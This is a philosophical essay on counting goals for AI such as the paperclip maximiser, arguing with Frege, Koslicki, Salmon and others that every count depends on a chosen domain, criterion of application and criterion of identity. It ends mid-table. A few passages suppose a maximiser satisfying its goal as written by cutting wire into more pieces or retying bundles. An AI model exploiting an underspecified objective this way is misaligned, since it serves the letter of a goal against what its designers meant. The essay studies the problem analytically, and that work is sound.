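# Counting goals for AI and the question of what counts as one

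## What a counting goal assumes

Under a counting goal, the value of a possible world (one complete way things could go) is the number of things of some kind in it. The best-known example is "maximise the number of paperclips", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced in 2003 and which is often used to illustrate a very capable machine with a very narrow aim. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom listed it with two other simple goals, counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating digits of pi for ever, and claimed that a machine with goals like these would be easier to create than one with human values.

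Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, doubts that the paperclip goal is simple, and calls it "radically underspecified". It leaves open whether staples or C-clamps count as paperclips, and whether clips count in a simulated world with the same structure as ours. It also leaves open whether a clip counts if it is so flimsy that it would snap on first use, or if it is 20 nanometres long and so unable to hold anything we would call paper. The answers matter to what a maximiser would make, because if 20-nanometre clips count, every ordinary clip is a waste of metal.

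Petersen's last and most important question is whether a clip just like the ones on our desks is still a paperclip if nobody could ever use it, because the machine is turning all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, that world contains hardly any paperclips, and the machine has much less reason to bring it about. Giving the machine a sample and asking for more things like it doesn't help, because the request doesn't specify which similarities matter. Petersen asks whether they would include the sample's history or the dust on its surface.

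The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Paper Clips from the People's Republic of China* (2023), a notice that keeps a 1994 anti-dumping order in force, gives customs officers a definition. It covers clips of any shape made wholly of base-metal wire between 0.64 and 1.91 millimetres thick, and leaves out binder clips, butterfly clips and clips with a plastic or vinyl coating. The minimum thickness excludes the 20-nanometre clip, but nothing in the definition excludes the flimsy one. Staples are excluded only because the definition starts from the words "certain paper clips", which the reader has to understand already. The notice also lacks a rule for telling one clip from two, which a count needs. Petersen's list has the same gap, because almost all of it concerns whether something is a paperclip.

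### Utility functions and ontologies

A utility function gives each possible world a number for how good that world is for the agent. A customer who cares only about how soon a pizza arrives might score each possible evening as minus the number of minutes spent waiting, so a 20-minute wait scores −20, which is better than −45 for a 45-minute wait. A counting goal is a utility function whose numbers come from counting something.

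An ontology is the set of kinds of things and states that a model of the world contains. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes a delivery drone whose map mislabels a highway as the destination, so the drone sets the pizza down in traffic. The map's ontology consists of roads and addresses. The wrong label is a false belief within that ontology, and correcting the map would fix it without changing the goal.

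Ontology change is more fundamental, because it replaces one model of the world with another that has different basic kinds. The discussion forum LessWrong gives the human example of a believer who lived to please God and then loses faith. That person no longer believes there is a God to please, and has to work out again what to want. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that when an artificial agent's model changes, a goal stated in terms of the old model may not be well defined in the new one.

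### The formula and its three inputs

For things of a kind F, a counting goal has this form:

**U(w) = the number of classes into which "same F" sorts the members of D(w) that are F**

In symbols, U(w) = |{x ∈ D(w) : F(x)} / ~|, where ~ means "is the same F as" and the bars count the equivalence classes.

D(w) is the domain, everything there is in world w, and its members are the candidates for being counted. F is a criterion of application, the rule for whether a candidate falls under the concept. "Same F" is a criterion of identity, the rule for whether this F and that F are the same F. Individuation means settling what is one thing of a kind and when two candidates are the same thing. Its result is a unit, which is what counts as one under the concept. Since w is a whole history, a clip that lasts a second adds as much to U(w) as one that lasts a century, unless the goal multiplies clips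 by the seconds each lasts, as in Yudkowsky's *Paperclip maximizer*.

A counting goal needs a criterion of identity even when D(w) is already a list of distinct things, because the list can hold several candidates for what we would call one F. *Conceptual Relativity Meets Realism in Metaphysics* (Marvan, 2016) discusses an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, a lamp with a detachable shade. The body with its bulb is a lamp, and so is the body with its bulb and shade. If the domain contains both, counting every F on the list gives two lamps in a room where we would see one. If the criterion says that two candidates are the same lamp when they share a bulb, both fall into a single class and the count is one.

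To count Fs, the relation "is the same F as" must divide them into groups that don't overlap. Each F must be the same F as itself, the order of comparison must not matter, and if x is the same F as y and y is the same F as z, then x must be the same F as z. Overlap fails the last condition. A lamp's body overlaps the whole lamp, and the whole lamp overlaps the shade, but the body and the shade share no part.

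In formal logic, too, saying that there are two of something requires the concept of identity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sortals* takes "there are exactly two Gs here" to mean that there is a G, there is a G not identical to it, and any G here is identical to one or the other.

### Five bent wires

Five bent wires lie well apart on a table. Three are 1 millimetre thick and two are half a millimetre. Four have the double loop of an ordinary paper clip, and the fifth is a ring. In the starting case, the domain is just those five wires, F is "consists of bent wire", and two candidates are the same F when they consist of the same wire. The count is five. Each row below changes only one of these three inputs from the starting case.

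| Input changed | New setting | Count |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 5 |
| Domain | The wires, plus every combination of them as a further object | 31 |
| Domain | Elementary particles only | 0 |
| Criterion of application | Consists of bent wire 0.64 to 1.91 mm thick | 3 |
| Criterion of identity | Has the same pattern | 2 |

The 31 comes from mereology, the formal theory of parts and wholes, whose classical version holds that any things together make up a further thing. Each of the five wires is either in a given combination or out of it, so there are 2⁵ − 1 = 31 combinations, excluding the empty one. In general, n separate items make 2ⁿ − 1 objects. Marvan notes this in describing Putnam's version, where three individuals make seven objects. The zero comes from compositional nihilism, the view that nothing has parts. Rosen and Dorr (2000) explain in *Composition as a Fiction* that a nihilist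 denies that there are houses and admits only particles "arranged house-wise". On the nihilist's view, the table has particles arranged clip-wise on it but no clips. A goal that counts clips among the objects a nihilist admits therefore has a value of zero in every world, unless someone adds a rule for counting arrangements.

Choosing between the three-object and seven-object descriptions can change what an agent with a utility function does. Putnam took the two descriptions to state the same facts, since anyone can convert one into the other. But an agent might be offered either five wires for certain or a coin toss between three wires and six. If it counts wires, the toss averages 4.5, so it takes the sure five. If it counts combinations, three wires make 7 objects, five make 31 and six make 63, so the toss averages 35 and the agent gambles. Both ways of counting rank every definite outcome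 in the same order, but they lead to different behaviour once there is risk. The criterion of identity also matters. An agent that counts patterns gains nothing from a sixth wire bent like the first, so it should invent new shapes instead.

One might object that we cannot choose the domain. In Marvan's account, Peter van Inwagen finds it incredible that convention could bring a sum into existence, and denies that there is any such object as the sum of a cat and a dog. If van Inwagen is right, there is a correct D(w), and whoever writes the goal can get it wrong. The count would still depend on D(w). On his view, the correct domain would also contain no paperclips, because things compose a further thing only when their activity constitutes the life of an organism.

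An older dispute concerns whether "same F" is an independent input. Peter Geach held that identity is relative to a kind, so that b and c might be the same river but not the same water. W. V. Quine replied that there is only one identity relation and that such cases involve different objects. On Quine's view, the last row of the table keeps the same identity relation but changes the objects from pieces of wire to patterns. Everyday speech often seems to support Quine. Two people who took the number 56, one at 10:25 and the other at 12:30, took the same bus if "bus" means the route and different buses if it means the particular run. One can rewrite the formula to fit Quine's view by putting patterns into D and counting with plain identity. Someone must still choose between pieces and patterns, but now does so when specifying D instead of "same F".

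### Cats, red things and things

Philosophers call a concept a sortal when it supplies both a criterion of application and a criterion of identity, and so lets us count the things it applies to. P. F. Strawson, who revived the term in 1959, wrote that a sortal "supplies a principle for distinguishing and counting individual particulars which it collects". "Cat" is the usual example, because we can count the cats in a kitchen without further instructions.

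The word "red" determines which things to include but not where one stops and the next begins. In 1994, Nicola Guarino and colleagues, working on how computers should represent knowledge, proposed that a concept allows counting if it never applies to a proper part of what it applies to. No part of a cat is a cat, but the parts of a red thing are usually red. If a red ball is on the shelf, so are its red top half, its red bottom half and its red thirds. Everyone can count red balls, but some philosophers conclude that nobody can count red things. Others say we can, but that the only possible answers are "none" and "infinitely many".

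"Bent wire" fails the same test, since half of a bent wire is usually a bent wire too. The count was five only because the domain D listed whole wires and not their halves, so D determined what counted as one, as a sortal would have done.

Even the criterion of application doesn't help with "thing", because everything meets it. Rosen and Dorr imagine a region that holds three particles with no parts, two of them stuck together so that they move as a unit, and ask how many objects it contains. A nihilist counts three. Someone following common sense also counts the stuck pair, making four. Under classical mereology, there are seven. Measurement can't settle the disagreement, since the parties agree about how every particle behaves. The psychologist Fei Xu does treat "physical object" as a sortal, but only by defining it more narrowly, as a bounded, coherent, three-dimensional body that moves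 as a whole. Context can also supply the missing unit, which is why we understand "three coffees" as three cups.

The boundary around sortals is blurry. Half a garden hose may well be a garden hose, yet shops count hoses without trouble. David Wiggins pointed out that the Pope's crown is made of crowns, so there is no definite number of crowns on the Pope's head, even though we know what a crown is. "Paperclip" looks much more like "cat" than like "red", at least for the paperclips we have encountered so far.

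### Two claims about units

Two claims are easily confused here. The dependence claim is that every count depends on a choice of unit, so the same world yields different numbers under different settings of D, F and "same F", as the five wires illustrate. The instability claim is that such units are unstable, either because in some worlds even a unit specified as carefully as possible yields no single number, or because the unit itself changes as the agent learns more or as one agent hands the goal to another.

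A number can depend on the choice of a unit or a concept and still be definite. A table's length is two only when measured in metres, but the length is not in doubt. Gottlob Frege observed that a pack of cards is one deck and also fifty-two cards, and both numbers are definite. Putnam, who argued for this dependence about as strongly as anyone has, accepted that there is a clear answer to how many objects exist once we fix the conceptual scheme. LessWrong's *Ontology identification* imagines a program that codes carbon atoms as type 6 and has a utility function that counts the type-6 objects bound to exactly four others, as in a diamond. The count is precise within that representation.

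A commenter on the forum post *But what if we actually want to maximize paperclips* uses this to object to the whole inquiry. The commenter argues that although the words "maximise paperclips" cover many possible goals, any actual machine has one specific goal and no more needs to work out what it is than an autopilot needs to work out what an optimal flight path is. This seems right about any system whose three inputs are complete. The commenter thereby concedes dependence, since the machine's task then has a unit built into it. The commenter's only answer to instability is to assume that the built-in rule gives one answer in every world the machine can reach, including worlds its designers never pictured. Petersen, by contrast, expects plenty of questions to be left over however many answers programmers put in ahead of time.

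That assumption seldom causes problems in ordinary counting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two rough rules are enough for most physical objects: objects in entirely separate places are distinct, and objects in the same place at the same time are identical. Those rules don't cover objects that partly overlap, or the question of whether an object today is the same one as yesterday.

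The same animals can also be counted by a clear unit, such as the individual, or by a disputed one, such as the species. In August 2025 the International Union for Conservation of Nature recognised four species of giraffe where it had previously recognised one. The New York Times (2025) reported that the change rested on new studies of DNA and skulls, that one outside biologist would have recognised eight species, and that the geneticist behind the DNA study thought the evidence could be read either way. The announcement would have quadrupled the score of an agent set to maximise the number of giraffe species, but it would not have changed the score of an agent set to maximise the number of giraffes.

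## Frege's view that a number belongs to a concept

The standard argument that every count depends on a concept comes from the mathematician Gottlob Frege. In *Die Grundlagen der Arithmetik* (*The Foundations of Arithmetic*, 1884), he asked what we are describing when we say how many there are. Number words don't describe things the way adjectives do, although "a thousand leaves" looks like "green leaves". Each leaf is green, and so is the foliage as a whole, but neither a leaf nor the foliage is a thousand.

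If you hand someone a stone, they can find its weight without further instructions. But if you hand them a pile of playing cards and ask for its number, they don't know whether you want the number of cards, of complete packs, or of points in the game of skat. For an ordinary pack, the possible answers include 1 pack, 4 suits and 52 cards. Thinking about the pile differently changes which number we give, but not the pile's colour or hardness. Frege concluded that if we can give an object different numbers with equal right, the number doesn't belong to that object. Similarly, one pair of boots looks and feels the same as two boots, so we can give either number without any physical difference.

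### Mill's aggregates

Frege's main opponent was the English philosopher John Stuart Mill, who took number to be a physical property of an aggregate (a heap or collection of things), namely the characteristic way in which the aggregate is put together or can be separated into parts. Frege replied that there is no single characteristic way. We can divide a bundle of straw by cutting every stalk, by separating the stalks, or by making two smaller bundles. Things with the same number also don't share a way of being put together, since a hundred grains of sand don't form a heap in the way that a hundred straws form a bundle.

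The things we count often aren't gathered into a heap. We can speak of the number of blind people in Germany without assembling them, and a thousand grains of wheat are still a thousand after the farmer has sown them. We also count events that lie thousands of years apart and things that have no location, such as the proofs of a theorem or the figures of the syllogism, the patterns of argument that Aristotle classified. Frege thought that if number were a physical property like colour, applying it to ideas would be as absurd as talking of a blue idea or a salty concept.

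Frege agreed with Mill that two apples differ physically from three, but he denied that this makes twoness itself physical. This matters for counting goals because, if Mill were right, a machine could read the number off a heap as a scale reads off its weight, without anyone specifying what to count. But a machine told to increase the number of a bundle of straw could either cut every stalk in half or retie the stalks into smaller bundles. Cutting would increase the number of pieces of straw and leave one bundle, while retying would increase the number of bundles and leave the number of pieces unchanged.

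### Zero moons

The statement that Venus has no moons is harder still for Mill, because there is no moon, and no heap of moons, for the number zero to describe. Frege's solution was to read the statement as a claim about the concept "moon of Venus", namely that nothing falls under it. He then treated all numbers the same way. "Four horses draw the emperor's carriage" assigns the number four to the concept "horse that draws the emperor's carriage". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottlob Frege* calls such a statement a higher-order assertion, because it is about a concept rather than a thing.

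A counting goal must include zero, because it has to assign a value to a world in which nobody ever makes a paperclip. A machine that compares outcomes may need that value before it has made its first paperclip.

Bertrand Russell found the argument from zero much better than the one about the cards. In *The Principles of Mathematics* (1903), he called it "conclusive up to a certain point", although he believed his own theory of classes could satisfy it. He recast the card argument as one about an army, which is one number of regiments and another number of soldiers, and complained that it rested on "too physical a view of objects". Russell did not consider the army to be the same object as its regiments. If he was right, no single object has two numbers, because the pack is one thing and the cards are fifty-two other things.

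Some more recent philosophers hold the opposite view, called composition as identity, on which a whole simply is its parts. In *Composition and Relative Counting*, Carrara and Lando use the example of Benelux, which is one multinational entity, three countries and a vast number of molecules. On this view, these are all the same portion of reality. Its defenders use Frege to explain how the same portion can be both one and three without contradiction. Carrara and Lando doubt that this works, because the more promising versions revise the notion of identity they were meant to preserve.

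For a counting goal, it makes little difference which view is right. If composition is identity, the army and its regiments are the same portion of reality, and the goal needs a concept to assign that portion a number. If Russell is right, each number already has a bearer, but someone still has to say whether the goal is about the army or its regiments. In the formula, his view moves the choice from F to the domain D.

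### Why the count is still objective

The philosopher George Berkeley had also noticed that a house with many windows is one house and that many houses make one city. He concluded that number is entirely a product of the mind. Frege accepted the observation but not the conclusion. We choose which part of the earth's water to call the North Sea, but once we have drawn the boundary, its area is a matter of fact. If we later draw the boundary elsewhere, the old statement about the area is still true, and we are just using the same words to make a different statement. Similarly, a botanist who reports the number of a flower's petals is stating a fact as much as one who reports their colour.

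Frege also considered the objection that a concept's number can change while the concept seems to stay the same, as when the number of subjects of the German Empire differed from year to year. He answered that the concept contains the time as a variable. Once we put in a date, as in "subject of the German Empire at the start of 1883, Berlin time", the same number belongs to it for all eternity. He also held that numbers assigned to concepts exclude one another as colours do. The number of cards in the pile is only 52, even though the pile itself may be both 1 and 52.

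### Which concepts can carry a number

Frege called the concept itself the unit, and in section 54 of the book he set two conditions that a concept must meet before a finite number can belong to it. It must isolate what falls under it "in a definite manner", and it must not "permit any arbitrary division of it into parts" (quoted from the English translation). "Letter in the word 'three'" meets both conditions because it separates the t from the h and the h from the r, and no part of the t is another letter in the word. "Red" is Frege's example of a concept that fails the second condition.

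Both conditions are less clear than they look. Koslicki (1997), in *Isolation and Non-Arbitrary Division*, begins by denying that isolation has to do with vagueness. If a rock with about the surface area of Connecticut went into orbit around Jupiter, it might be unclear whether Jupiter had gained a moon or only some debris. If someone kept stirring salt into a bowl of sugar, it would at some point be unclear whether the bowl still held sugar. The concepts *moon* and *sugar* both have borderline cases, but we count moons and don't count sugar, so vagueness can't explain the difference.

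Koslicki then offers two readings of isolation:

- **Discreteness.** No two things that fall under the concept share a part.
- **Boundary-drawing.** For any part of a thing that falls under the concept, it is definite whether that part lies inside the boundary that the concept draws around the thing.

Discreteness describes the easiest cases of counting, but it rules out too much. Some printers join the f and the i of "first", so that the curl of the f doubles as the dot of the i, and the printed word still has five letters. Conjoined twins who share a liver are two people. The boundary-drawing reading allows for such sharing, and it also explains why the waves on the sea are hard to count. The trouble with waves is that our concept doesn't settle where one stops and the next starts. Koslicki prefers this reading, and it does fit the examples better. It seems to let vagueness back in through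 the word "definite", though. Koslicki's answer is that Frege wanted a perfectly precise language, and that someone who studies ordinary counting may relax the requirement. Mountains have fuzzy edges and we count them anyway. (Whether overlapping candidates ever leave a count without a definite answer is a further question.)

The second condition depends on what "arbitrary" means. Suppose that a concept permits arbitrary division only if every part of a thing that falls under it, however small, also falls under it. Then "water" would pass a test meant to exclude it, because a hydrogen atom is part of water but is not water. On Koslicki's weaker version, a concept permits arbitrary division if we can divide the thing in many careless ways and still get more of the same. We can do this to water with a spoon, but we can't do it to a building. There are still exceptions among both countable and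 uncountable things. Sawing up furniture seldom gives us more furniture, yet we count pieces of furniture, not furniture as such. Line segments are easy to count, although we can cut one almost anywhere and get more line segments.

Koslicki doesn't find a rule without exceptions, and suspects that some of our habits may have no deep reason behind them. English speakers count carrots but not asparagus. If asparagus became so expensive that people bought it by the spear, they might begin to speak of "an asparagus".

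"Paperclip" fits both conditions well. We can usually tell where one clip ends, and cutting a clip in half leaves no clips. "Piece of wire", like "bent wire", fits the second poorly, so a machine that maximised pieces of wire would spend much of its time cutting. This would satisfy the goal as written, because cutting produces more pieces. For someone writing a counting goal, Section 54 is useful mainly as a warning about concepts like "piece of wire", but it doesn't help them decide whether a staple is a paperclip.

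### When two counts add up

Mill thought that even 1 = 1 could be false, because one pound weight may not weigh exactly as much as another. Frege answered that Mill was confusing a statement of arithmetic with its applications. Pouring two measures of liquid into five gives seven only if the liquids don't react in a way that changes their volume. If they do react and we get less than seven, 5 + 2 = 7 is still true, and we were wrong to apply it to those liquids.

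Counts have similar conditions. Write N(F) for the number of Fs. The number of things that are F or G is then:

**N(F or G) = N(F) + N(G) − N(F and G)**

The last term is zero only if no F is a G. If there are six paperclips and four gifts on a desk, and one of the gifts is a paperclip, then nine things on the desk are paperclips or gifts. A definition that Frege tried, but later found incomplete as a definition of the numbers themselves, shows why. The number n + 1 belongs to a concept F if there is an object *a* that falls under F and the number n belongs to "F, but not *a*". On this definition, we count by taking away one thing at a time until nothing remains. If we count the paperclips and the gifts separately, we take away the shared object twice, but if we count them together, we take it away once.

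A second condition is needed because counting takes time. Suppose one drop of water is near the top of a window and another is below it. We count each drop, but before we add the counts, the first drop runs down into the second, leaving one drop on the glass. One and one still make two, and as Frege's dated concepts would lead us to expect, "drop on the glass at noon" has the number two and "drop on the glass at a minute past noon" has the number one. Our mistake was to use the earlier counts for the later time. Adding them gives the later total only if no drop has merged, evaporated, split or arrived in between. The mass of the water, unlike the number of drops, stays the same when the drops merge.

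The two conditions are easy to confuse in a stocktake. Suppose warehouse A counts 10,000 paperclips at nine o'clock. At ten, a lorry takes 1,000 of them to warehouse B, which counts 6,000 at eleven. The counts add up to 16,000, but there are only 15,000 clips. The first condition fails because the 1,000 clips that moved fall under both "clip in A at nine" and "clip in B at eleven", even though no clip merged with another, vanished or was ever in two places at once. Using the same time in both concepts removes the error.

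This problem is larger for a goal that scores a whole history. If a machine adds up yearly stocktakes, it counts a clip that lasts twenty years twenty times. To count the clip once, the machine must recognize it as the same clip each year.

### Geach's step from number to identity

Peter Geach, who held that identity is relative to a kind, thought that Frege had supplied most of the argument for this view. If "x is one" is an incomplete way of saying that x is one F, then "x is the same as y" should be an incomplete way of saying that x is the same F as y. Geach said it had always surprised him that Frege did not agree. Number and identity are connected, because if x is not y, then x and y are two.

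Alston and Bennett (1984), in *Identity and Cardinality*, point out that the parallel between Geach's view and Frege's is inexact. On a view that truly matched Geach's, the pile of cards itself would have a number, which would be one pack-wise and fifty-two card-wise. Frege assigned the number to a concept instead of the pile. Alston and Bennett don't think this difference weakens Geach's position much, since the two approaches fit the same examples, but they think both he and Frege are wrong.

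Alston and Bennett's counterexample is a list: the greatest prime number below 38, Jim's copy of *Rasselas*, yesterday's thunderstorm, President Reagan and Syracuse University. These have nothing in common beyond being items, but if each name picks out exactly one thing, and no two pick out the same thing, there are five of them. Alston and Bennett say that nobody needs to ask "five what?", or "the same what?" when comparing two of them. They concede that questions with "same F" can help clear up what someone meant. If you melt down a gold coin and make a new one from it, a visitor might ask whether this is what you showed him last time. You don't know whether by "this" he means the gold or the coin, so "the same gold but a different coin" answers both possible questions.

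A follower of Frege can reply that the five items do share the concept of being the thunderstorm or Reagan or one of the others. Alston and Bennett accept that there may be such a concept, but deny that anyone has to use it to count. They seem right about short lists.

Carrara (2009), in *Relative Identity and the Number of Artifacts*, also rejects Geach's inference, but defends Frege. On Carrara's account, Frege needs the concept to say what we are counting, but does not need a special kind of sameness for each kind of thing. If someone points at a table and says "that is one", we don't know whether they mean one pack or one card. Once they say "pack", the claim is that for any packs x and y on the table, x = y, where "=" is ordinary identity. On Geach's view, by contrast, if Tom and Bob are different human beings but the same herald, the set that contains just Tom and Bob has two members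 as human beings and one as heralds, and has no size apart from these counts.

Artefacts seem to favour Geach's view, because people readily say that a repaired vehicle is the same car but not the same sheet of metal. Carrara traces the appeal of Geach's view to the word "artefact", which is no more a sortal than "object" is. Sharing the same original material can't make two artefacts the same, since a carpenter can turn a table into a chair. The maker matters for paintings but hardly at all for mass-produced goods. To answer "how many artefacts are in this room?", we therefore have to choose a narrower word, such as "car" or "fork", for which function and structure might supply a criterion of identity. It doesn't follow that each narrower word has its own identity relation.

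Carrara's objection to the inference succeeds, because one can accept Frege's view of number and still keep a single identity relation, though Geach's thesis might still have other support. As a goal, "maximise the number of artefacts" is much less well defined than "maximise the number of paperclips".

### From Frege to counting goals

Applied to goals, the argument runs as follows:

1. Things have a number only under a concept that settles what counts as one of them.
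2. The value of a counting goal in a possible world is the number of things of some kind in that world.
3. With a goal such as "maximise the number of paperclips", things fall under the concept in virtue of physical facts.
4. The same physical facts allow for several concepts, and these give different numbers.
5. Therefore, the physical facts about a world settle the value of such a goal only together with a choice of concept.

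If Alston and Bennett are right about lists, the first premise is too strong as a general claim, but it holds for goals like maximising paperclips. A machine with the task of preserving five named objects could keep score by going through the names. A machine that maximises paperclips must be able to score worlds that contain clips nobody has named, and worlds that contain no clips. Alston and Bennett say that lists fail here, because many collections are too large to list and the members of an empty collection cannot be listed.

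Frege's view also requires more than a noun to fix the number. Carrara and Lando report an example from the philosopher Byeong-uk Yi, in which four small squares make up one large square. Under the concept "square", we might count one, four or five, because the noun leaves the size of the unit unspecified. If each small square has an area of one square inch, the answer under the concept "square with an area of one square inch" is four.

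The first premise does not depend on the part of Frege's wider project that failed. In 1902, Russell showed him that his system for deriving arithmetic from logic contained a contradiction, but the fault lay in an axiom that Frege added after 1884. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frege's Logic, Theorem, and Foundations for Arithmetic*, the basic laws of arithmetic follow without that axiom from a consistent principle, now known as Hume's Principle. Numbers still belong to concepts under this principle, and the number of Fs equals the number of Gs if and only if we can pair off the Fs and the Gs one to one.

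The second premise merely repeats what a counting goal is. A goal that maximises kilograms of paperclips falls outside it.

The third premise is only that whether something is a paperclip depends on physical facts, such as what the metal is like and how somebody has bent it. This is compatible with Frege's claims that number is not physical and that we can count things that aren't physical. For example, Frege gives the number of figures of the syllogism as four, and notes that the number of signs for them could be different, since one thing may have several signs. A goal that counts inscriptions of the figures has a physical premise, because a printer can make more of them, but a goal that counts the figures themselves does not, because no rearrangement of matter would produce a fifth. "Paperclip" could be an intermediate case if Petersen is right that a clip might have to be useful to someone.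 The relevant facts would then include facts about people and their purposes, and the premise would hold only if those in turn depend on physical facts.

The cards, the boots and the straw all support the fourth premise. Russell's objection doesn't affect this premise, because it is about the same facts, not the same object. Even if an army is a different thing from its regiments, the same facts give us both. Someone might object that one of the available concepts is privileged because it matches divisions in nature. That would be a reason to choose that concept, but the goal would still have to specify it.

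The argument supports its conclusion, the dependence claim, well. The instability claim would need a further premise that Frege's arguments don't supply. His examples of the North Sea and the German Empire count against the instability claim, since in both cases the answer is definite once we have fixed the boundary or the date.

We also can't use Frege to show that the unit in a real goal is stable. Koslicki explains that Frege required every concept to have sharp boundaries, so that any object either falls under it or doesn't, and that he regarded vague words as a defect of ordinary language that a proper logical language would not contain. His definite counts are counts under sharp concepts, and "paperclip", as people ordinarily use it, is vague.

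## The view that counting is a kind of measuring

On Frege's account, the number of oranges on a table is the number of things that fall under the concept "orange on the table", so it has to be a whole number. But people often give answers that aren't whole numbers. Salmon (1997), in *Wholes, Parts, and Numbers*, imagines three oranges on a table. Someone cuts one of them exactly in half, eats one half and leaves the other. Any schoolchild will say that two and a half oranges remain. No collection has two and a half members, however. If the leftover half is an orange, there are three oranges on the table, and if it isn't, there are two.

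Calling half an orange an orange doesn't help much, because if someone eats half of the leftover half, the child's answer becomes two and a quarter, and a quarter of an orange is surely not an orange. Salmon came across the puzzle when a student in his logic class at Princeton asked why "at least two but not at least three" has to mean exactly two rather than two and a half. In standard logic, it provably means exactly two.

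### Salmon's proposals

Salmon first tries adding "2.5" to the language of logic as a new number word that works like "two" and "three". In standard logic, those words describe how many members a class has, and nothing can be half a member of a class. "There are exactly two oranges" would also still be true, although we would reject it as an answer.

Perhaps the child is saying how much orange there is. Treating a count as an amount works for oranges because they are all about the same size, but it fails for pumpkins. A yard with one pumpkin weighing a few ounces and another weighing 600 pounds has exactly two pumpkins. And if we tell the child to ignore the amount and just say how many oranges there are, the answer is still two and a half.

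Another possibility is that "two and a half oranges" is short for "two oranges and one orange-half". Salmon objects that this implies there are exactly two oranges, which is incompatible with there being exactly two and a half. The reading also conflicts with arithmetic. Two and a half equals five halves, but there aren't five orange-halves on the table unless we include uncut halves, and then there are thousands, because one can cut an orange in half in so many ways.

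Salmon's preferred solution is that numbers belong to pluralities, meaning things taken together, relative to a counting property. The half is not one of the oranges, but it counts for one half among them. The same items number two and a half relative to "orange", three relative to "detached portion of orange" and two relative to "whole orange". As in Frege's account, the number depends on a concept, but the concept now has to determine how much each item counts for as well as which items count.

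Salmon offers this tentatively, because it has an odd consequence. If we add half of a fourth orange to the table, there should be three oranges, since 2½ + ½ = 3, although only two are whole and the two halves come from different oranges.

### Liebesman's counting function

David Liebesman turned Salmon's suggestion into an explicit rule. In *Counting as a Type of Measuring* (2016), he argues that to count is to apply a particular measure function. A measure function assigns numbers to things in a way that reflects relations between them, as a weight in pounds does. Von Götz, in *Counting Partial Objects*, sets out the function as a sum of two terms:

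**#(F, X) = the number of Fs in X + the sum of f(F, y) for every y in X that is not an F**

X is the collection we are counting, and f, which context supplies, gives the fraction of an F that each remaining item is. On Salmon's table, the two whole oranges contribute 2 and the half contributes 0.5, so the count is 2.5. Liebesman adds that the second term must be less than one, or there is no count. Von Götz guesses that Liebesman wanted to avoid counting several partial bagels as one bagel.

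The difficult part is f. Liebesman points out in *Partialhood* (2022) that being a partial orange is different from being part of an orange. If a few discarded seeds lie beside two oranges, there are still exactly two oranges. A bedroom window is part of a house but not a partial house, and a half-built house is a partial house, though there may be no house it is part of.

Liebesman doubts that we can define "partial" in more familiar terms. A partial bagel needn't be on its way to becoming a bagel or left over from one, since a company could bake half-bagels for customers who avoid carbohydrates. And discarded pith is left over from an orange, yet it isn't a partial orange. He instead defines something as a partial F if it can affect a count or a measurement of Fs. This may be good enough for studying language, but it is circular for someone writing a goal, who needs to know what is partial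 to work out the count. Half a paperclip has half the metal of a whole one and may be unable to hold any paper, and the definition doesn't settle whether to count it as a half or as zero.

### Whether we still count by identity

Liebesman also argued in 2015 that we never count by identity, the method logic textbooks use when they define "exactly two" with "not identical to". *Counting by Identity* (2016), a reply, objects to how he generalised from fractions and measurements to all counting. It argues that measurement sentences don't have a counting sense, so people who think we count by identity don't need to account for them. It then uses Liebesman's evidence about measurement sentences against his argument from fractions.

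Given Liebesman's formula, "never" seems too strong. The formula's first term is the number of Fs in X, and to find this we have to know whether this orange and that one are one orange or two. When every item is whole, the second term is zero and the formula gives the same answer as Frege's account. Liebesman's function therefore extends ordinary counting to leftovers but doesn't replace it, and a goal that uses it still needs a criterion of identity for the whole items.

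### Counting two and a half oranges, or measuring them

*How To Count 2½ Oranges* (Snyder and Barlew, 2019) defends the older view of counting by arguing that the phrase "two and a half oranges" is ambiguous. In the counting sense it means two oranges and one half-orange, and in the measuring sense it means two and a half oranges' worth of orange. A smoothie made from packaged pulp can contain two and a half oranges in the measuring sense even if nobody put an orange into the blender.

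They support this with tests from ordinary speech. We can point at Salmon's table and say "those are two and a half oranges", but we have to say "that is two and a half oranges" when we point at the smoothie. "Two and a half oranges' worth" is a natural answer about the smoothie but an odd one about the table. If a second table holds two and a half oranges that are half as big, it has the same number of oranges as the first but not the same amount.

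Salmon had objected that splitting "two and a half" into separate claims breaks up an expression that works as a unit. Snyder and Barlew compare the expression to "large and small apples", where "large" describes some of the apples and "small" describes others. They accept the consequence that, strictly speaking, there are only two oranges on the table.

This dispute is part of a larger one about scales. On the traditional view, the possible results of counting are discrete, with nothing between two and three, while those of measuring are dense, with a further value between any two. Frege similarly held that whole numbers and real numbers are used to answer different kinds of question. Some linguists reply that all scales in language are dense, since "two and a half" can answer "how many oranges?". Snyder (2020) argues in *Counting, measuring, and the fractional cardinalities puzzle* that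 a "how many" question isn't always a request for a count. For example, the answer to "how many ounces of water are in the beaker?" can be 2.38, which gives a volume.

The tests are good evidence that both senses exist, which is hard to explain if counting and measuring are the same thing. But the ambiguity doesn't explain why some halves add up and others don't. Von Götz observes that we readily call three top halves of oranges one and a half oranges, but hesitate to call three front halves of cars one and a half cars. The description sounds better at a junkyard, where only the amount of metal matters. The pieces' origin matters too. The front of a Volkswagen Beetle and the back of a pick-up truck count as one car more readily if someone has just sawn a single strange vehicle into those two pieces. Von Götz proposes that we can add pieces together when we can imagine assembling them into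 something close enough to a normal whole.

Fractions of novels can't be added as freely as fractions of oranges. In *Splitting atoms in natural language*, Haida and Trinh (2021) consider someone who has read half of a Dostoyevsky novel and a quarter of a Tolstoy novel, and judge that this person has not read three quarters of a novel. Their measure adds fractions only when the parts come from the same novel and don't overlap. For example, chapters 1 and 2 together with chapters 2 and 3 make three chapters, not four.

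### Two stocks

Suppose stock P has 10 whole items, and stock Q has 9 whole items and 4 halves. Which is larger depends on the rule:

| Rule | Stock P | Stock Q | Larger stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count wholes only | 10 | 9 | P |
| Add up the amount, in wholes | 10 | 11 | Q |
| Count detached pieces | 10 | 13 | Q |

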